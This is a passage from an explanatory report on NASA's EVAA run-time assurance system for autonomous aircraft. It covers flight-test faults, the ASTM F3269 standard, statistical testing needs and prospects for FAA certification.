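When the two helicopters first flew together in June 2023, ADS-B position reports sometimes reached the S-76 late or dropped out for 10 to 45 seconds. Baccheschi and colleagues trace the problem mainly to software that fell behind while reading messages from the receiver, after the team had worked from an unclear interface document. The receiver was also a model sold for ground use. A helicopter at 100 knots travels about 1,690 feet in ten seconds, more than three times the 500 feet of horizontal separation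 that ACAS Xr uses to define a near miss. Even the most accurate avoidance algorithm would therefore have been working from the wrong position.

The team solved this for the planner by sending the other helicopter's navigation data over a test radio link. NASA warns that such a link may not exist in ordinary operations, so an air taxi cannot count on receiving this data from every airplane it meets.

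A second fault was in the data network, which sent some messages between the helicopters only once, so a brief interruption could lose them for good. The test displays also did not check the connections properly and showed an unhealthy system as healthy, so the crew lost time on encounters that could not work. In an aircraft without a pilot, the same fault in an integrity manager could leave a monitor without data while the system reported no problem.

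On the first automatic approach under EVAA's control, the helicopter did not level off 30 feet above the ground as the team expected. The altitude from its navigation system did not match the reference that the software assumed, so the software overestimated the helicopter's height. The crew corrected this during the maneuver, and the team raised the target to 100 feet. A terrain monitor that used the same altitude would overestimate its clearance by the same amount and would not detect the error.

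The remaining fault came from how EVAA controlled speed. To reach each point on time, it kept correcting the helicopters' ground speed as the wind changed. A helicopter changes speed by tilting its nose up or down, and it responds with a delay, so the corrections caused a slow rocking motion. The nose moved up to 5 or 6 degrees each way, with one cycle about every five seconds. A new speed controller reduced the rocking but did not remove it, and in a few cases the pilots found it bad enough to switch the automation off.

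The rocking appeared in simulators, so simulation can find this fault if the aircraft model is detailed enough. The late position reports and false health displays appeared only in flight. This difference suggests that the Resilient Autonomy simulators could probably reveal weaknesses in the maneuvers and the traffic-avoidance logic. They were less likely to reveal a slow receiver or a wrong altitude reference, because each simulator supplied the data its builders expected. NASA acknowledges in its article on the four builds that simulation data have limits.

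#### What the pilots reported

The helicopter flights also produced some of the few published ratings from people who flew with EVAA's software. After each encounter, the research pilot rated the workload on a ten-point scale. The ratings ranged from 3 to 7 and averaged 4.5. In the encounters with ACAS Xr, workload was lowest when the software flew the escape automatically.

The pilots were less satisfied with the display for setting up encounters. They found it usable but rated it poor for situational awareness, and they asked for a warning when the health of the data changed. Some complaints concerned the tablet itself, which was heavy, hard to read in sunlight and too sensitive to touch. Baccheschi and colleagues do not claim statistical significance because there were so few pilots and encounters. The ratings also come from test pilots who knew that a conflict was coming, so they are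 not evidence of how an ordinary pilot would react if the aircraft turned without warning on a routine flight.

### Did EVAA ever restrain a learned program?

NASA began EVAA to allow the use of software that can learn, but no published account describes a learned controller flying with EVAA's monitors supervising it.

| Tests | What flew the mission | What could take control |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, 2012 | A course toward terrain, from the autopilot or a remote pilot | Ground avoidance |
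| Traveler, 2017 | A waypoint follower | Airspace and ground monitors |
| Resilient Autonomy, from 2020 | A person with a joystick, in the X-Plane demonstration | EVAA's safety monitors, in simulation |
| Helicopters, 2022–2023 | Planned routes or pilots | One avoidance program at a time |

This arguably matters little, since the safety proof does not depend on how the mission software works. If a waypoint follower and a neural network bring the aircraft to the same position at the same speed and angle, the monitor should respond identically.

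The argument depends on both programs bringing the aircraft to the same conditions, and they may not. Suppose a drone must bank 45 degrees to the left to escape and can roll at 30 degrees per second. The roll takes 2.5 seconds from a 30-degree right bank and 3.5 seconds from a 60-degree right bank. At 45 knots, the drone travels another 76 feet in that extra second. The trajectory manager can allow for this if its model is accurate at 60 degrees of bank, but a waypoint follower that never banks beyond 30 degrees would not test that part of the model.

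A learned program might also trigger many more takeovers. If a fault made one recovery in 500 go wrong, a cautious waypoint follower that needed a recovery once in 100 flight hours would expose the fault about once in 50,000 hours. A learned program that kept steering toward the safety limits and needed a recovery every minute would expose it in a little over eight hours. Tests with mission software that rarely needs a recovery can therefore make a safety system look more reliable than it would be in the use NASA designed it for.

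Engineers could look for such faults with a simple program that sends random but flyable commands, and would not need a learned one. The commands would bring the aircraft to its boundaries at many speeds and angles. Virtual obstacles would let engineers run these tests in the air without risking a real collision, and a virtual slope beside a virtual no-fly zone would make two monitors compete for control as often as they wanted.

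## Could a regulator certify an aircraft built this way?

The FAA certifies aircraft and the equipment installed in them, so an architecture can't be certified by itself. An applicant would have to show that one particular aircraft, with its own monitors, autopilot and rules, is safe enough for its intended use. A regulator could plausibly accept that case for a small drone flying over unpopulated land. The case is much harder to make for a pilotless aircraft that carries people or flies over them. There is no public sign that the FAA has approved EVAA for either use.

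The *A42 Lit Review* (2021), a draft from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, describes EVAA as seeking FAA certification, but NASA's stated aim was only to give the FAA data from a working example to review. Skoog's 2016 plan required only permission for particular flights. For the flight without a safety pilot or radio link, he intended to make an airworthiness case "based on human equivalency".

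### What the industry standard requires

ASTM F3269, a standard for bounding an untrusted function with run-time assurance, is the closest thing to a set of rules for such an aircraft. ASTM lists four kinds of trusted component: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. The developer derives requirements for these components from the standard, adds the requirements to the aircraft's specification and verifies them.

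The 2017 edition distinguishes hard limits from soft limits. Crossing a hard limit creates a hazard, and the 2021 edition counts any such crossing as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The soft limit comes earlier and triggers the recovery. To set the distance between the two, the developer adds up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Suppose a drone is flying at 45 knots straight toward a geofence. Its sensors take 0.2 seconds to deliver a position, the monitor and switch take 0.1 seconds, and the recovery takes 0.3 seconds to begin. The drone covers 46 feet in those 0.6 seconds. A turn at a 45-degree bank carries it another 180 feet toward the fence, and the developer adds a 50-foot buffer. The soft limit should therefore be about 276 feet from the fence. If each position arrived a second later than the developer assumed, the drone would travel another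 76 feet before turning and cross the fence by 26 feet.

The standard also requires developers to work out coverage, meaning the conditions in which the protection works. If *M*_i is the set of conditions that monitor *i* can handle and *R*_j the set in which recovery *j* works, then

coverage = (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …)

If the monitors work in winds of up to 30 knots but the developer has verified the escape turn only up to 20, coverage ends at 20 knots.

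*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, gives a stricter test. The group includes an FAA software specialist and the Boeing engineer who chaired the standard's revision. The paper requires every operating point to have both a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery and an available recovery that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or rule out flying at that point.

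Under the formula, the narrowing gap in the earlier example could count as covered, because each monitor had an escape from its own hazard. The stricter test excludes the part of the gap where no maneuver avoids both hazards, so the developer would have to make EVAA's monitors act earlier or keep the drone out of such places.

### How Armstrong's work entered the standard

Skoog says Armstrong's part in the standard grew out of its work with the FAA on Auto GCAS and data integrity. His team checked its findings against the views of the ASTM working group that wrote the first edition. The team also briefed ASTM and the FAA in May 2017, the month EVAA began to fly, and ASTM published the standard that autumn. Two FAA specialists in small airplanes, David Sizoo and James Brady, had written the 2016 paper on cheap autopilots with Hook, Skoog and Matthew Clark of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

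Hook and Skoog claim a larger role for NASA. According to their slides, the FAA responded to EVAA with "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy", and the working group was set up to capture the concept. They don't name the person at the FAA who said this. The basic idea was older than EVAA. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture, in which a simple, dependable controller protects a more capable one.

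The 2017 illustration has only one monitor, so it leaves out what was new in EVAA. ASTM's text does, however, advise designers ranking several recoveries to consider the state of the aircraft, the relative outcomes and how long each recovery takes. EVAA's consequence values cover the outcomes, but the highest-consequence rule does not directly account for recovery times.

The second edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) drops "unmanned" from the title and may apply to parts of piloted aircraft and to ground systems. A human can serve as either the untrusted function or the recovery function. Developers can upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval, which suits mission software that improves every few months.

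The standard now allows for several monitors. Nagarajan and colleagues, who wrote while ASTM was still voting on the text, credit the EVAA papers with influencing this part. The designer must supply a clear priority rule so that the switch always receives one unambiguous selection. A tie between two monitors would violate that requirement unless the designer had decided in advance how to resolve it. The standard leaves the choice of rule to the designer, so it gives the least guidance on arbitration, the part of EVAA that most needs a regulator's judgment. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on arbitration among monitors.

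Mike Vukas, the FAA specialist in the group, contributed an example in which an autopilot keeps learning in flight. A trusted recovery function protects against the autopilot's errors, and the pilot is the second backup, which a drone without a pilot would lack. The example shows that FAA staff took the method seriously, but it does not commit the agency to approving such an autopilot.

The 2021 edition of ASTM's F3269 standard appears to be the newest, and a catalog entry still listed the standard as active in June 2026. FAA acceptance is a separate step, which the agency can announce in a public notice. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* accepts another ASTM standard, with the agency's additions. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA outlines acceptable means of compliance for small drones flying over people* reports a similar notice, due in October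 2025, for one company's method. There appears to be no such notice for F3269, but the FAA could still agree to its use in a single certification project without announcing it.

### What EVAA changed, and why it matters to a regulator

Hook and Skoog give only brief reasons for EVAA's four departures from the 2017 illustration, so the middle column of this table is partly interpretation.

| EVAA's change | Purpose in certification | Related provision in the 2021 edition |
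|---|---|---|
| Several monitors instead of one | Engineers can verify each hazard separately | Allows several monitors under a clear priority rule |
| Integrity manager instead of an input manager | Gives evidence that the monitors' data are believable | Input manager must validate data and check consistency |
| Recovery controller divided between coupler and autopilot | Lets the developer reuse an existing autopilot and its evidence | Developer may divide functions among modules |
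| Second switch | Keeps the monitors working after a failure or in an emergency | Recoveries may preserve reduced operation |

The revision brought the standard closest to EVAA on data integrity. The 2017 input manager combined sensor data and monitored the sensors' state. The 2021 version also accepts unverified data if it validates them before a monitor uses them. For checks based on known models of behavior, the standard refers readers to a technical report that Hook presented for ASTM. Accepting unverified data could reduce costs, because a developer might use an uncertified sensor if a trusted program could catch its errors.

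The standard covers several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to output the same data. Both of EVAA's switches can affect what steers the aircraft, so an applicant would have to show that one always takes precedence or that both belong to a single run-time assurance system.

EVAA's priority rule is also hard to reconcile with the standard's definition of a hard limit. The Moral Compass may let a drone cross a geofence to avoid a midair collision, but the 2021 edition counts any violation of a hard limit as a failure. The standard does allow limits to change during flight, so a developer could define a geofence that stops applying when a collision is imminent. The developer would have to define this exception during design.

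Replaceable Rules of Behavior create a similar problem, since the regulator would have to approve every table the aircraft might load. There are 8!, or 40,320, ways to rank eight kinds of harm, even without ties. If the regulator fixed the top three and let local authorities rank the other five, only 120 orders would remain, few enough to test each one. Fixing the top three would also stop an operator from ranking a delivery above a life.

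### Which parts need the strongest evidence

UAH explains that airborne software is certified at levels ranging from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. In the 2016 scheme, the monitor, switch and recovery must meet the level required for the hazard, but the autopilot need not.

Hook and colleagues sketch the assurance case for a cheap autopilot in a small airplane. An assurance case is the structured argument an applicant would present. The pilot is responsible for safety, and the pilot's training and certificate are the evidence that this is reasonable. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time. The monitor blocks the autopilot if the airplane is already in an unsafe condition. If the autopilot is steering toward one, the monitor disconnects it early enough for the pilot to recover. The applicant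 must prove that the monitor does this reliably and that the pilot has the skill and time to respond.

The minimum goal was for the autopilot not to reduce confidence in the existing airplane. That goal is fairly modest because small airplanes were already dangerous. Hook and colleagues count more than 300 fatal accidents a year from 2001 to 2010. They also cite an estimate from the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee that autopilots would halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in cloud. A regulator who rejects a useful autopilot for lack of paperwork may therefore also cause deaths.

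Much of this case doesn't apply to an aircraft without a pilot. The developer can't cite a pilot's training as evidence, so it has to prove by analysis and testing that the automatic recoveries work. The level D software that NASA flew on the helicopters would need much stronger evidence to serve as the trusted part of an aircraft with people aboard.

The untrusted function still needs some evidence of its own. Hook and colleagues write that it "need not be a total black box", and that the case is stronger if the developer can show it works under specific conditions. The 2017 edition likewise tells manufacturers to design and test the function so that it performs as intended.

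A simple calculation shows why:

accident rate = *d* × *q*

Here *d* is how often the mission software needs rescuing per flight hour, and *q* is the probability that the trusted part fails in a rescue. In the earlier example, one rescue per 100 hours and one failure per 10,000 rescues gave one accident per million hours. If that rate is taken as an illustrative target, software that needs rescuing every minute, which is 6,000 times as often, requires a trusted part that fails only once in 60 million rescues. A poor mission program can thus require a trusted part far more reliable than testing could show.

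The calculation assumes that the trusted part is no more likely to fail in real rescues than in the tests used to estimate *q*. A fault shared by the mission software and the monitors would break this assumption. Suppose one in 100 of the mission software's dangerous errors comes from a false position that also misleads the monitors. The trusted part would then fail in at least one rescue in 100. If a rescue is needed every 100 hours, that means at least one accident per 10,000 hours, or 100 times the target rate.

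### How many clean tests would be enough?

Skoog proposes that an aircraft earn trust by following its rules through many hazardous tests, which would produce evidence much faster than ordinary flying. If a drone meets a serious hazard once in 100 hours of ordinary flying, 30,000 staged hazards would require as many rescues as 3 million of those hours. But he told Aviation Week only that the data should be "sufficient" and didn't give a number.

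The formula applied earlier to DROID's five recoveries has a simple approximation for large numbers of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the highest failure probability *p* consistent with *n* failure-free tests at 95 percent confidence is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The table applies this to the target of one accident per million hours.

| How often the mission software needs rescuing | Acceptable failures of the trusted part | Failure-free tests needed |
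|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Once an hour | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Once a minute | 1 in 60 million | 180 million |

After one failure, the developer could still support the claim, but the first requirement would rise from 30,000 tests to about 47,000. If the developer then changed the software to fix the fault, the earlier tests would count only if the change could not have affected their results.

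Simulators can run enough tests. One simulator could run 30,000 one-minute tests in about three weeks, and even 180 million would take less than two weeks on 1,000 simulators running at ten times real speed. Making the tests representative is much harder. EVAA's trusted part is deterministic, so repeating an identical test adds no evidence. The tests have to vary the terrain, wind, speed and sensor errors roughly as they vary in service.

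The total can also hide how little some situations were tested. If only 300 of the 30,000 tests involve two hazards at once and all of them succeed, they support only the claim that the failure rate for such conflicts is below about one in 100. Flights are also needed to catch faults that simulators miss, such as the late position reports in the helicopter tests, even if there are too few to establish a failure rate.

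Skoog's comparison with humans sets a more reachable target. Hook and colleagues calculate more than 11.6 deaths per 100 million person-miles in small airplanes, assuming two people aboard and a speed of 100 miles per hour. They also report about 550 deaths a year in just over 300 fatal accidents. These figures imply roughly one fatal accident per 80,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, an aircraft would have to fly about 240,000 hours without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse than that. A fleet of 100 could do so in 100 days of continuous flying. The helicopter campaign with EVAA totaled only 71.7 hours.

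Regulators might not accept that benchmark, because by the same figures people in small airplanes were more than 11 times as likely to die per mile as people in cars. Showing by testing that a system meets the stricter threshold of one failure in a billion hours would require 3 billion hours without a failure. Testing on the scale Skoog proposed could support a claim of human equivalence, but stricter claims would have to rest mainly on analysis of the trusted code.

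ASTM already has a standard for proving the reliability of low-risk drones through flights under FAA oversight. ASTM's *Revision of F3478-20 Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability* (2025) aims to refine the standard's rules on retesting after design changes and on how long parts may stay in service. The revision supports Part 108, the FAA's planned rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The standard might be the easiest path to approval for an EVAA-equipped drone, since flight experience could supplement other evidence that its monitors work.

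### Where EVAA stands in 2026

NASA once planned to take EVAA beyond a reference design. GovConWire's *MTSI to Help NASA Establish Framework for FAA Certification of Autonomous Aircraft* (2018) reported that MTSI would write code for EVAA and set up a certification framework with Armstrong. MTSI later produced its own derivative, SAFE, but neither MTSI nor NASA has announced an FAA certification based on the work.

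Warwick reported deliveries of the software to several other agencies, and NASA says the Defense Department, the FAA and Alaska's bush pilots were looking into how to use it. NASA's air-taxi researchers were also considering it, and later flew it on the two helicopters. These reports don't show routine use on any aircraft.

NASA refers anyone interested in EVAA to Armstrong's technology transfer office, which manages it. NASA describes collaboration with the Defense Department and the FAA on future versions as only "potential". The terms for obtaining the software are unclear. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA releases 2025-2026 software catalog with over 1,200 tools* (2025) notes that NASA offers most of its programs to the public free but limits some to US citizens or government use.

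Shield AI made the most recent flights connected with EVAA in November 2025, using its successor software, with Skoog's company as a partner. The flights suggest that the method has a commercial future, but a certificate for the successor would not cover NASA's code.

ASTM has been preparing for more automated aircraft in general. Its *Revision of F3201-24 Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software* (2025) began in March 2025 to support drone flights beyond the operator's sight. In May, ASTM (2025) announced a white paper on rules that mention a "pilot" or "flightcrew". The paper argues that an automated system can meet such a rule's safety purpose if the aircraft performs as safely and predictably as the rule intends. Wes Ryan, who chairs the committee behind the paper, wrote about EVAA with Skoog and Hook in 2020. According to Unmanned Airspace, the committee believes the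 rules for small airplanes can cover many uncrewed aircraft without new rulemaking, though some may need special conditions.

The white paper's approach would help EVAA, because a rule requiring a pilot to avoid terrain could apply to the terrain monitor instead. But it does not settle who decides when two such duties conflict. Aerospace America's *Aviation standards group to address automation centric design paradigm* quotes an earlier ASTM paper's question about who has authority in an emergency "when the pilot is replaced by automation". Ryan told the magazine that the industry needs more consensus and more guidance from regulators.

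ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026, current as of July) gives developers a way to explain to a regulator how they have divided tasks between the pilot and the aircraft. ASTM states that the guide is not a means of complying with any regulation. The guide also assumes that a human pilot is in command, aboard or elsewhere, so it does not cover flights with neither a pilot nor a radio link, which EVAA's developers hoped to make possible.
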